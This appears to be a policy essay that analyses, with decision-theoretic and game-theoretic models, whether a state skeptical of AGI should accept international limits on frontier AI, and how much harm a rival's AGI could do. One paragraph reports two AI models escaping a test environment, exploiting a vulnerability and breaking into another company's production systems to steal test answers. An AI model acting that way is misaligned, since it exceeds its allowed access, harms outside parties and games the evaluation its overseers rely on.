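# What an AGI-skeptical state risks by accepting limits on frontier AI, and how it can protect itself

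## What a skeptical state is being asked to accept

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most or all economically and militarily important thinking work at least as well as people. Experts disagree about when it will arrive and how much it would change relations between states. Some who expect it soon want governments to agree on frontier limits, which are restrictions on building the most capable AI systems, known in the industry as frontier systems. One example is a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train such a system.

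To a government that thinks AGI is distant or overrated, accepting a limit on frontier AI looks like a small sacrifice. The government would give up something it had not planned to build, or did not expect to gain much from, and it might get trade concessions or calmer relations in return. This is probably a good deal if the government is right about AGI, but if it is wrong, it may have given up its place in the technology that decides the balance of power because it misjudged the technology's value.

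A skeptical state is a government that thinks AGI is unlikely to arrive soon or shift the balance of power. The convinced state is the other party to the agreement, and it expects AGI to matter greatly. These labels do not imply that either state is right. The skeptic may turn out to be correct, and a convinced government could waste a fortune on a technology that disappoints.

The last term is regret, which is the difference between the outcome of a choice and the outcome that the best available choice would have produced in the same circumstances. A state can suffer great harm and have little regret. Suppose a state signs the treaty, its rival reaches AGI anyway, and the state suffers badly. If the state lacked the chips to compete and would have fallen just as far behind without the treaty, its regret at signing is close to zero. If it had a strong program a few months behind its rival's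 and shut that program down to comply, its regret may account for most of the damage. An adviser who confuses regret with harm will blame the treaty for losses that signing it did not cause.

### Three ways to doubt AGI

AGI skeptics can doubt quite different things, so a government should know which doubt it holds before signing any agreement.

A skeptical state may think that AGI is impossible or decades away. If it is wrong, AGI could arrive while the treaty is in force, and the state would have no plan for it. A limit that works also keeps the rival from building AGI, so the state faces this risk only if the limit fails. That could happen if the rival cheats or withdraws, if the negotiators set the ceiling too high, or if researchers find a way to build AGI that stays under it. A government that thinks AGI is impossible gives up the least, in its own view, by signing, but it has little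 reason to watch for these failures and will be the least prepared for them.

A milder doubt is that AGI will come but spread slowly. Companies, ministries and armies take years to reorganize around a new tool, so a latecomer has time to buy or copy what works. If this view is wrong, the latecomer won't have that time. The doubt is reasonable if AGI has to spread through a whole economy before it matters, but AI that designs better AI doesn't need to spread beyond the laboratory that built it. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the AI company Anthropic argued in research published in June 2026 that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code merged into its own codebase. That share doesn't measure speed, and writing code is only part of research. Still, a belief in slow diffusion is most likely to fail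 inside the laboratories, and outsiders see least of what happens there.

A government may also accept that AGI will matter economically but doubt that it will matter militarily, perhaps because it thinks nuclear weapons and geography settle the major military questions. If it is wrong, it will lose its security even if it protects its markets. This view is weakest on cyber operations, because an AI that can find software flaws for a company can also find them for an intelligence service. Nolan describes an episode that OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026. Two of its models broke out of a closed test environment, found a previously unknown vulnerability, and then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, so the models were far from a war-winning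 weapon, but the episode makes it hard to draw a clear line between economic and military AI.

This last kind of skeptic also believes it would give up growth by accepting a limit, while a government that expects nothing from AGI sees no such loss. A state that expects growth will either resist the limit or ask for an exemption for civilian systems. Since the same general-purpose system can serve a bank or an army, a broad exemption would allow much of what the limit was meant to stop.

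A skeptical government can underestimate its risk by treating its doubts about AGI's arrival and its spread as independent. It might put the chance of AGI within the treaty's life at 20 percent, and the chance that AGI would then spread fast enough to hurt it at another 20 percent, for a combined risk of 4 percent. But the second figure has to be the chance of fast spread given that AGI has arrived early. If AGI comes sooner than the government expected, the government has probably underestimated how fast AI improves, and is likely to have underestimated how fast it spreads for the same reason. If the chance of fast spread in that case is 70 percent, the combined risk is 14 percent.

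### Who the skeptic is

Discussion of US-China agreements usually casts China as the AGI skeptic. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers were unconvinced that AGI was imminent. These advisers saw current methods as a promising step toward AGI but probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and their policy centered on getting AI into use. The AI+ Initiative promotes adoption, and other plans aim to supply more computing power and data to small firms as well as large ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of major investment in a crash program like the Manhattan Project.

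Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, gives a similar account from a meeting in Tokyo in December 2025. An expert from a leading Chinese university told participants that there was some interest in AGI in China, but that the idea drove neither Party policy nor the investment decisions of most entrepreneurs and local governments. This account rests on one unnamed source, and Kulacki also notes that the big Chinese companies are pursuing AGI.

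China's skepticism about AGI has since become less clear. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), who writes from a security policy center at Tsinghua University, notes that Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of its competitor Z.ai, have both recently discussed AGI in public. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping devoted one of the four parts of his speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai to AI safety, and called for AI to remain always under human control. Xiao also recalls the shock in Silicon Valley at how close a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had come to the American frontier.

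This should shift an adviser's view somewhat. Founders of AI companies have their own reasons to talk about AGI, and they do not set state policy. Xi's call for human control would suit a government worried about fraud and cyberattacks as well as it would suit one worried about AGI. But the best evidence for Chinese skepticism dates from 2025, and a year is a long time in this field, so neither side in a negotiation should treat that skepticism as settled.

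A government's policy does not reliably show what it believes about AGI. A government that thought AGI would be decisive, but could not buy enough advanced chips to compete for it, might also invest in applications because the money would achieve more there. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that it is unclear whether China's leaders consider AGI desirable. A government that expects AGI but does not want it may look like a skeptic from outside. It might sign a limit eagerly because it believes AGI is coming, which is the opposite of a skeptic's reason, and it would care a great deal whether the limit held.

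The US government could come to hold the same doubts. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that the Biden administration reportedly built its semiconductor export controls partly to secure a lead in AGI. They describe the Trump administration as more skeptical about AGI and more concerned with keeping American technology globally dominant. They made this remark in passing in 2025, and it fits less well with the executive order and presidential memorandum of June 2026, which Xiao describes as placing AI security within national security. But a government can want to lead in AI, as it might in aircraft, without believing in AGI. Administrations also change faster than treaties do, so a United States that is convinced about AGI when it signs could be skeptical a few years later.

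Calling a state skeptical is a simplification, because people within it can disagree. In either country, the head of a laboratory may expect AGI within a few years while the officials who negotiate the treaty do not. The beliefs that matter are those of the people who set the terms and pay for the preparations. A smaller country with no frontier laboratory can also be skeptical. It would have no existing program to give up by signing, but it would lose the option to start one.

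### What is on the table in December 2026

Nothing that Washington and Beijing have announced so far restricts what either may build. Xiao notes that the two governments held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024, and that Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to restart it only in May 2026. China's commerce ministry announced that the first session of the new dialogue had taken place in September, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

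Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. Before the meeting, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He added that China took the same view, but The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted curbs.

The summit produced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next meeting due by November, and a channel through which each government can alert the other to AI incidents. Both governments confirmed these steps (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026), but it was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House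 calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the name is no evidence that either government expects machines to outdo people, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind.

Before the November round, the US and China each described what they wanted to discuss, and neither agenda included a limit on development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On the Chinese side, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from the state-linked commentary account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), drew on a person involved in the negotiations and listed three topics: a shared grading of AI risks, rules for reporting incidents (including deadlines and consequences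 for failing to report), and a larger voice for China and other countries.

It is unclear whether the round took place. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the talks should cover next, still had a caption describing the meeting as scheduled for that month.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterward that both favored minimum guardrails for AI but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, and that he opposed strong regulation, as reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed on human control of military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions";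 in the other, the rule covers only a "major military operation". The second version would leave out most of what armies do with AI. Both versions concern how a state uses AI, so a government could fully comply while training the most powerful system in the world.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed "Pacing the Frontier", the call that comes closest to a frontier limit. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. Experts told Nolan that the signatories worried that no company could credibly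 slow down alone. Some experts favor an agreement like those on nuclear arms, in which each side accepts limits and can check that the other is keeping to them.

### Forms a limit could take

If one of these efforts leads to a frontier limit, negotiators could choose from several designs or combine them.

- A training-compute ceiling forbids anyone to train a model with more than a set amount of computation.
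- A capability threshold obliges developers to stop, or to seek permission, once a model can do certain things in agreed tests, such as carrying out AI research unaided.
- A fixed ratio holds the parties' computing power or largest systems in a set proportion to each other, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did for battleships.
- A temporary pause halts frontier development for a stated period, after which the parties may resume unless they agree to extend it.

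The choice of design matters to a skeptical state, perhaps more than it realizes, because each design affects the gap between the two parties differently.

### The questions an adviser has to answer

The questions below begin with what is at stake and end with remedies. A reader whose answer to the second is that a rival's AGI could do the state little harm can stop there, because no safeguard would be worth much money or diplomatic effort.

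1. Would the state regret signing more than refusing, both if AGI proves decisive and if it does not?
2. How much harm could a rival with AGI do to a state without it?
3. Could the limit leave the state behind for good, even after it has changed its mind and is free to compete?
4. Could a partner that understands AI better use the agreement against it?
5. Would the state notice its mistake, and could it leave the agreement in time?
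6. What chips, staff and knowledge can it keep within the limit, and how fast could it catch up with them?
7. Can it write terms into the treaty that would compensate it if AGI arrives, and would the other side honor them once it had the upper hand?

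## Comparing the regret of signing with the regret of refusing

A skeptical government has to decide whether to sign before it knows what AGI will turn out to be. It can still estimate the results of signing and of refusing in different scenarios, and compare the mistakes it might make. The estimates will be guesses, but working through them shows which ones affect the decision.

### The decision table

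Decision theorists list the available actions and the possible states of the world, then assign a payoff to each combination. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) first eliminate any action if another is at least as good in every state and clearly better in at least one. Choosing among the rest is harder because the best action usually differs from one state to the next. They hold that there are several reasonable ways to choose but no single best one.

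The skeptical state can sign or refuse, and three possible worlds are enough to show the problem. AGI may prove unimportant, because nobody can build it or because it changes little. It may be decisive and controllable, or decisive and uncontrollable. The payoffs below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | AGI unimportant | AGI decisive, controllable | AGI decisive, uncontrollable |
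|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of signing | +1 | −20 | −10 |
| Payoff of refusing | 0 | −12 | −100 |
| Regret of signing | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Regret of refusing | 1 | 0 | 90 |

If AGI is unimportant, a state that signs gains a little, perhaps in trade concessions. If AGI is decisive and controllable, the state does badly whether it signs or refuses, because its rival will probably build AGI first. Refusing is somewhat better because it leaves a small chance of winning. With an 8 percent chance of a victory worth +80, and −20 otherwise, the average outcome is −12. If AGI is uncontrollable, a race ends in a catastrophe worth −100, while a limit that gives developers time for safety work averts most of the damage.

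Each regret is the best payoff in a column minus the payoff of the choice made. The largest regret is 8 for signing and 90 for refusing, so a state that wants to minimize its largest regret should sign. But if the state drops the uncontrollable world from the table, the largest regrets are 8 for signing and 1 for refusing, and it should refuse. Two governments that agree AGI is unlikely could therefore still reach opposite decisions if only one of them takes loss of control seriously.

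The signing row also depends on how well the limit works. Its payoffs are for a limit that slows the leading state and gives more time for safety work, but does not stop AGI. If the limit stopped AGI everywhere, the −20 would disappear and signing would be better in every column. If the leader ignored the limit, the catastrophe would hit the signatory too, so both payoffs in the uncontrollable column would be −100. Refusing would then carry no regret in that column, and the comparison would be back to 8 against 1.

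Most treaties would fall between these extremes. Suppose the limit has a probability q of turning the −100 into −10. Refusing then has an expected regret of 90q in the uncontrollable world, which exceeds 8 when q is above about 9 percent. On these numbers, a leaky treaty is still worth signing if q is above that threshold.

### The break-even probability

Expected value is the usual way to choose when a state is willing to put probabilities on the possible worlds. It multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds up the results. With the uncontrollable world left out for the moment, this gives a simple rule. Let p be the probability that AGI is decisive, g the gain from signing rather than refusing if AGI is unimportant, and L the regret of signing if AGI is decisive. Signing is better on average when

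(1 − p) × g > p × L, which is the same as p < g / (g + L).

If wrongly signing brings eight times the regret of wrongly refusing (L = 8, g = 1), refusing is the better choice once the probability that AGI both arrives early and spreads fast exceeds 1/9, or about 11 percent. A government that puts this probability at 4 percent instead of 14, because it wrongly treats early arrival and fast spread as independent, would sign when it should refuse.

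Under this formula, a convinced state also has two ways to persuade the skeptic to sign. Trade concessions that raise g from 1 to 3 would increase the break-even probability to 27 percent. Help with preparations that cut L from 8 to 4 would increase it to 20 percent.

Even a very small probability that AGI would be uncontrollable can change the answer again. If a state thinks AGI has an 85 percent chance of being unimportant and a 15 percent chance of being decisive, and is sure that decisive AGI would be controllable, refusing comes out slightly ahead of signing, at −1.80 against −2.15. Signing comes out ahead if the state shifts 0.4 of those 15 percentage points to AGI being decisive and uncontrollable. That is roughly one in forty of the cases in which AGI is decisive, and nobody can estimate such a risk that precisely.

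Better forecasting may not settle the matter in time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that reasonable experts disagree about AGI for substantive reasons and may keep disagreeing until events resolve the underlying questions. It advises decision-makers not to wait for consensus and to favor investments that are useful in several scenarios.

### Choosing without probabilities

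Minimax regret is a rule for people who cannot agree on probabilities or do not trust them. They find the largest regret each action could bring, then choose the action whose largest regret is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage devised the rule as a variant of an older one, associated with Abraham Wald, that guards against the worst payoff.

*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) illustrates the difference with a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away has a payoff of −1 whether or not it is sound. Using it has a payoff of 1 if it is sound and −10, for an injury, if it is not. Someone who only wants to avoid the worst payoff will throw the ladder away no matter how many tests suggest it is safe, which Savage considered absurd. In the two-world table, a government following the same rule would refuse to sign even if its analysts had strong but inconclusive evidence that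 AGI was a bubble. A rule based on regret avoids this problem because it also counts the gains lost through excessive caution.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) uses minimax regret to choose how a laboratory should divide its computing power before anyone knows how well safety research works. Among the fixed rules tested, committing early had little downside unless the safety work also made the AI more capable. Gan's model has a regulator overseeing one laboratory, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a treaty, but a state deciding whether to sign faces much the same problem of committing before the facts are known.

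The main objection to the rule is that it ignores probabilities. The uncontrollable world determines the result in the three-world table whether its chance is 10 percent or one in a billion, which gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the worlds to include. In the two-world table, the rule compares only g and L, so it leads to the same choice as expected value with a 50 percent chance of decisive AGI, an odd assumption for a skeptic to act on. Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, notes that the rule is meant for decision-makers who can't assign probabilities. A skeptical state already considers decisive AGI improbable. It should probably use minimax regret to find out how much depends on that belief, and make the decision using expected value over a range of probabilities.

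Savage also discussed the statistician Herman Chernoff's objection that adding an option nobody chooses can change which of the original options the rule recommends. He compared this to telling a butcher, "Seeing that you have geese, I'll take a duck instead of a chicken." He answered that nobody he knew of claimed the rule found the best action. He regarded it as a rule of thumb for situations in which "best" has no practical meaning.

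This can easily happen in a decision about AGI. Suppose an aide adds a crash program that is certain to win the race, with payoffs of −5, +80 and −120 in the three worlds. The best payoff in the controllable world is now +80, so the largest regret of signing rises from 8 to 100. The largest regret is 92 for refusing and 110 for the crash program. The rule now recommends refusing, although it recommended signing without the crash program.

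### Racing from behind

The aide's main mistake was to count winning the race as an option. No government can choose to win, and a state behind its rival can only choose to keep racing from behind. Refusing is therefore worth −12 in the controllable world, not +80.

If the state compared the treaty with owning AGI, L would rise from 8 to 100 and the break-even probability would fall from 11 percent to about 1 percent. Almost any skeptic would then have to refuse, despite a 92 percent chance of losing the race to AGI. Opponents of a treaty can make this comparison without noticing if they describe what AGI would do for the country but leave out the odds of getting it first.

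The opposite mistake is to assume that the state would lose anyway and treat the regret of signing as zero. That may be right for a state that lacks the chips to compete, but not for one with a 40 percent chance of winning. If victory is still worth +80 and defeat −20, refusing would be worth +20, the regret of signing would be 40, and the break-even probability would fall to about 2.4 percent. A state should estimate its own chances of winning at least as carefully as it forecasts AGI.

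Ministers may disagree about either estimate. Savage adapted his rule for groups whose members want the same things but hold different probabilities. Each member calculates how much expected value each option would lose compared with the option that member thinks best, and the group picks the option whose largest loss is smallest. Suppose the foreign minister puts the probability of decisive AGI at 5 percent, the science minister puts it at 30 percent, and both ignore loss of control. Refusing loses 0.55 by the foreign minister's estimate and signing loses 1.7 by the science minister's, so the group should refuse. Savage called this rule "flagrantly undemocratic" because a view counts the same whether one member holds it or twenty. He also warned that members might lie about their probabilities to get their way.

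The government may never find out whether its skepticism about AGI was right. Bonanno points out that the standard rule assumes decision-makers later learn which state of the world they were in. But if a limit holds and AGI never appears, a signatory can't tell whether AGI was impossible or the treaty prevented it. Experiments reviewed by Bonanno found that people tend to prefer options that keep them from learning what they gave up. That may make signing attractive to officials, but the same uncertainty would make a successful limit hard to defend at home, since voters would see its drawbacks and could only guess at its benefits.

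### When waiting is worth something

The table compares the options as if the state had to decide once and for all. If the state can learn more before committing, keeping its options open has a value of its own.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced this idea for the development of wild land. An owner who waits can still develop the land later, but development can't be undone. An owner who may learn more about what the wilderness is worth therefore has a reason to wait, even if they don't mind risk. Economists call the extra value of waiting quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, so it exists only where there is uncertainty and a chance to learn.

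A government that is unsure whether to sign has to ask which of its own choices would be harder to undo. Signing could be harder to undo if the state disbands its research teams and sells its chips. Refusing now leaves it free to sign next year, provided the other side still wants a treaty and nobody has lost control of an AI in the meantime. Nobody can uninvent AGI, which is a good argument for the world as a whole to go slowly, but it does not by itself show that a single state should sign.

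A right to leave the treaty could make signing the better choice. Suppose the state in the example puts decisive AGI at 20 percent and leaves out the uncontrollable world. Signing is then worth −3.2 and refusing −2.4, so it should refuse. Now suppose the treaty lets the state leave, and that leaving after an early warning would cut its loss if AGI proves decisive from 20 to 14. If the warning were certain to come in time, signing would be worth −2.0, which is better than refusing. The exit right is worth less if the warning might come too late, and signing is better only if the chance of a timely warning is above two in three.

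Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's case for waiting also assumed that information would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed the land. This is only partly true of AI. A government can learn a lot by watching other countries and testing existing models, but some of the best evidence about what larger systems can do comes from building them. A limit would cut off that evidence for everyone who complied.

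*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that can scale a technology up but never back down, and that learns about the dangers partly by scaling and partly by waiting. The policy with the best worst-case guarantee is a cap on how fast the firm can scale, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. Two rival states have no regulator above them, so the result is only suggestive here. Still, a state that is unsure about AGI would probably do better with a ceiling that the parties regularly review than with a permanent one.

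### What a laggard gains from a mutual pause

The rival makes its own choice and may respond to the skeptic's, which game theory can model but a decision table, treating the rival's behavior as part of the world, does not. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Belgian university KU Leuven, models two states that each choose to race or pause. It concerns artificial superintelligence, a higher bar than AGI, defined as AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all economically relevant work.

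The model has five quantities:

- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability.
- σ is uncertainty about the technology. The larger it is, the less the leader's advantage counts.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing the race safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- C is the cost of losing control of the AI, which both states bear. A safe victory is worth 1.
- s is the level of safety. A pausing state has s = 1 and a racing state has s = 0.85, which means that a racing winner loses control 15 percent of the time.

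In this model, a state that pauses still develops AI, but more slowly and safely, and when both states pause, one of them still wins. The word "pause" is misleading because the model describes something closer to a limit that slows everyone down than to a ban.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). With Δ = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, that is 73 percent, which leaves 27 percent for the laggard. A state that races while the other pauses gets a boost of B = (1 − s)/σ, or 1.5 in this case. The laggard's chance of winning rises to 62 percent if it races alone and falls to 8 percent if only the leader races.

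These chances give the laggard's expected payoffs. The middle columns give these payoffs before subtracting the expected harm from lost control, which the last column shows.

| | Payoff if W = 1 | Payoff if W = 0.2 | Cost to subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Both race | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.15 × C |
| Only the leader races | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.14 × C |
| Only the laggard races | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.09 × C |

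Roussel and colleagues calculate how costly lost control must be for a laggard to keep pausing when the leader pauses. Writing P for the leader's 73 percent chance, the laggard's cooperation threshold is

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1.

With these values, the right-hand side is 3.79 × W − 1. If the winner takes everything (W = 1), the laggard keeps pausing only if losing control would be at least 2.8 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If the laggard puts W at 0.2, the threshold is −0.24. Since the harm from losing control can't be negative, this laggard prefers a mutual pause however little it fears that outcome. The same is true for any W below about 0.26. Doubts about whether the technology is possible also lower the threshold. Doubling σ to 0.2 reduces it from 2.8 to 1.2 at W = 1.

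The threshold measures the laggard's temptation to race while the leader holds back. That fits a laggard that signs and cheats better than one that openly refuses, because a leader whose rival has refused will probably race too. For a state deciding whether to sign, it is more useful to compare a mutual pause with a mutual race. The laggard's payoff is 0.27 in the pause and 0.23 in the race, even when the winner takes everything and losing control does no harm beyond forfeiting the prize. If both sides race, the laggard is no more likely to win than if both pause, and any victory is less safe. The danger in signing is that the leader races anyway, which would leave the laggard with 0.08.

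### When the two states hold different beliefs

Roussel and colleagues assume that both states see the dangers the same way. They leave differing beliefs to future work, and suggest an extension in which states disagree about the cost of losing control. A skeptical state and a convinced one are more likely to disagree about W than about that cost, because the skeptic doubts that winning would bring much advantage.

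Putting different values of W into their formulas gives a rough idea of what this leaves out. Suppose the leader believes that W is 1, the laggard believes it is 0.2, and each knows what the other thinks. The leader will keep to a mutual pause if C is at least 0.39. Its threshold is low because it expects to win even a slow race. The laggard will keep to the pause whatever the value of C. An agreement can therefore hold if losing control is as bad as winning is good (C = 1).

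But this agreement depends on the laggard staying skeptical. If the laggard comes to share the leader's view, its threshold rises to 2.8. With C still at 1, its best choice is then to race whatever the leader does, and the leader's best reply is to race too. A convinced state that wants a lasting limit therefore has reason to worry about its partner losing its skepticism, because that is when the partner will most want to leave.

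A skeptical state may also underestimate how much it would lose if its partner broke the agreement. Excluding the harm from losing control of AI, a laggard that pauses while the leader races gets 0.02 less than it would in a mutual race if W is 0.2, and 0.15 less if W is 1. A state that believes W is 0.2 when it is actually 1 will therefore expect only about a seventh of the real damage, and will probably spend too little on checking that its partner complies.

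*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organization RAND, also assumes that both states have the same information and beliefs. In its basic model, two countries start from equal positions and exactly one is certain to build AGI, so the model excludes the possibility that AGI is impossible. The winner gets A and the other country gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that holds back while the other accelerates has a chance x, below one-half, of winning.

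A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, though they would both be better off if neither did. If the loss is larger, they face a coordination game, in which each holds back as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

Two countries with different beliefs can be in different games. Take x = 0.3, B = 20 and c = 10, which are again invented numbers. A convinced state that puts A at 100 sees a gain of 16 from accelerating, so it wants to accelerate. A skeptic that puts A at 30 sees a gain of 2 and is happy to hold back. The skeptic may then sign in good faith and expect its partner to have equally little reason to cheat. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions among their model's limitations and say that such differences would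 change the countries' choices.

Beliefs about timing matter too. In a version of the model with repeated rounds, the countries collect ordinary returns from AI until AGI arrives. The less likely AGI is to arrive in any one round, the more those returns count. A skeptic that expects many rounds will care mostly about how a limit affects its economy in the meantime, while a convinced state will focus on what it could gain from AGI.

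Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic about restraint. Tan argues that RAND's result applies before a race begins, when the countries can still choose whether to have one. Once a race is under way, a catastrophe would hurt the follower as much as the leader, so the harm cancels out when a state compares going first with going second, and the catastrophe gives neither state a reason to wait, however severe it is. In the decision table, this is the case where the leader ignores the limit and both payoffs in the uncontrollable column are −100.

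Tan's conclusion depends on the follower getting almost nothing. If the follower's share of the prize is S, the value at which a state rushes to deploy AGI is proportional to 1/(1 − 2S). Raising S from 0 to 0.4 multiplies that value by five, and the reason to rush disappears as S approaches one-half. A skeptical state that expects latecomers to do well would therefore not feel the pressure Tan describes, though its rival might.

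The follower's payoff has a different name in each of these models, but it strongly affects the results in all of them. A government could be quite wrong about when AGI will arrive and still lose little by signing, as long as coming second is tolerable. If coming second would be a disaster, even a small chance that AGI proves decisive may be too large to ignore. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, observe that the case for racing to superintelligence assumes that states understand what it would do for the winner, and that a state without that understanding has no motive to race.

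## How much harm a rival's AGI could do to a state without it

In the decision table, a state whose rival built a controllable AGI first lost 20 points. That figure covers very different outcomes, from slightly slower economic growth than the rival's to losing the power to choose its own government. An adviser can improve on it by estimating how bad and how likely each outcome would be.

### Four grades of loss

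The mildest loss is slower growth than the rival's. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI agents would turn capital into labor, so a country's economic power would depend on its AI systems and how many advanced chips it has to run them. A state without AGI would lose export markets, but it could still buy much of what its rival's AI produced, and might even grow faster than it does today.

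The next grade of harm is weaker bargaining power. The rival would own medicines, designs and AI services that the state wanted, and would need less from the state in return. It could demand a vote at the United Nations or a lease on a port in exchange for access. Each concession might be too small to fight over, but the total could be large.

Falling behind in conventional military and cyber power is worse, because the rival could read the state's communications, shut down its networks, and win a limited war over a disputed island. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "subnuclear dominance" for the power to subdue adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence.

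The worst grade of harm is loss of sovereignty, in which the rival decides who governs the state or what its main policies are. This would require a decisive advantage, meaning a lead that lets one state keep imposing its preferred outcomes on others. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a similar definition and think it is not at all clear that such an advantage is possible.

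### The case for a decisive advantage

The argument that AGI could give one state this much power has three steps, and each depends on the one before.

A rival with AGI could widen its lead by automating AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. They don't assume that progress would speed up by nearly that much, but even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year. A state that began that year one year behind and kept working at the ordinary pace would end it ten years of ordinary progress behind.

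The leader then uses this research capacity to develop weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues list a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and new kinds of drones. They think superintelligence would also speed up every later military innovation.

Finally, the leader disables its rivals' nuclear deterrents. New sensors might find their submarines, and AI might locate their mobile missile launchers. Missile defenses would stop any missiles that survived the first attack. A state that no longer feared retaliation could dictate terms to its rivals, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that it might be as overwhelming to them as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs.

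The first step has the most evidence, since AI already writes most of the code at one leading laboratory. But research also needs experiments, which take chips and time, so the speedup could level off. The second step requires factories, trained crews and working supply lines, which AI can't produce as quickly as it produces designs. The leader would also have to finish before others caught up. The AI Security Institute, a British government research body, found that models anyone can download trailed the best ones on cyber tasks by six to ten months in 2025, and by less in early 2026. It cautioned that this might not hold for the larger advances made since.

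### Why nuclear deterrence might survive

The third step has attracted the most detailed criticism. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the Stanford political scientist James Fearon argues that for this step to hold, AGI would have to enable either a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defense, and that neither is likely against a state that has taken care to protect its arsenal.

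To disarm a nuclear state, an attacker has to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same time. If the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 nuclear launchers, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one survives. The attacker also can't rehearse the operation against the real target. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the odds of success when thousands of uncertain steps have to go right and can't be tested together.

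A single cyberattack on the command system could stop every launcher from firing, so their chances of firing might not be independent. Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. The defender can also disconnect the command system from outside networks and print its codes on paper.

A state without AGI can also deploy decoys, move its launchers at random, or deliver weapons by routes that missile defenses don't cover. Fearon mentions smuggled bombs and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered Russian torpedo that seems to have been developed partly in response to American missile defenses. Fearon uses North Korea to show how far deterrence can protect a weak state. It has a tiny economy and 2 percent of China's population, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion.

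One objection is that a superintelligent AI might find a method that nobody has thought of. Fearon replies that if AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, there are infinitely many threats and no way to prepare for them. That is a good reason not to base a defense budget on hypothetical weapons, but it does not show that such weapons are impossible. Fearon concedes that his argument could fail if AGI could control the minds of the people who run the arsenal.

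An attacker may not need a perfect strike either. Patell and Guest write that it has to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it would accept, and that a ruthless leader might accept the loss of a city. They still consider the technical conditions demanding, and cite forthcoming work by Coates that finds a decisive advantage unlikely. For a well-armed state, the chance of losing its deterrent is probably small, but not small enough to ignore.

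### What a nuclear arsenal doesn't protect

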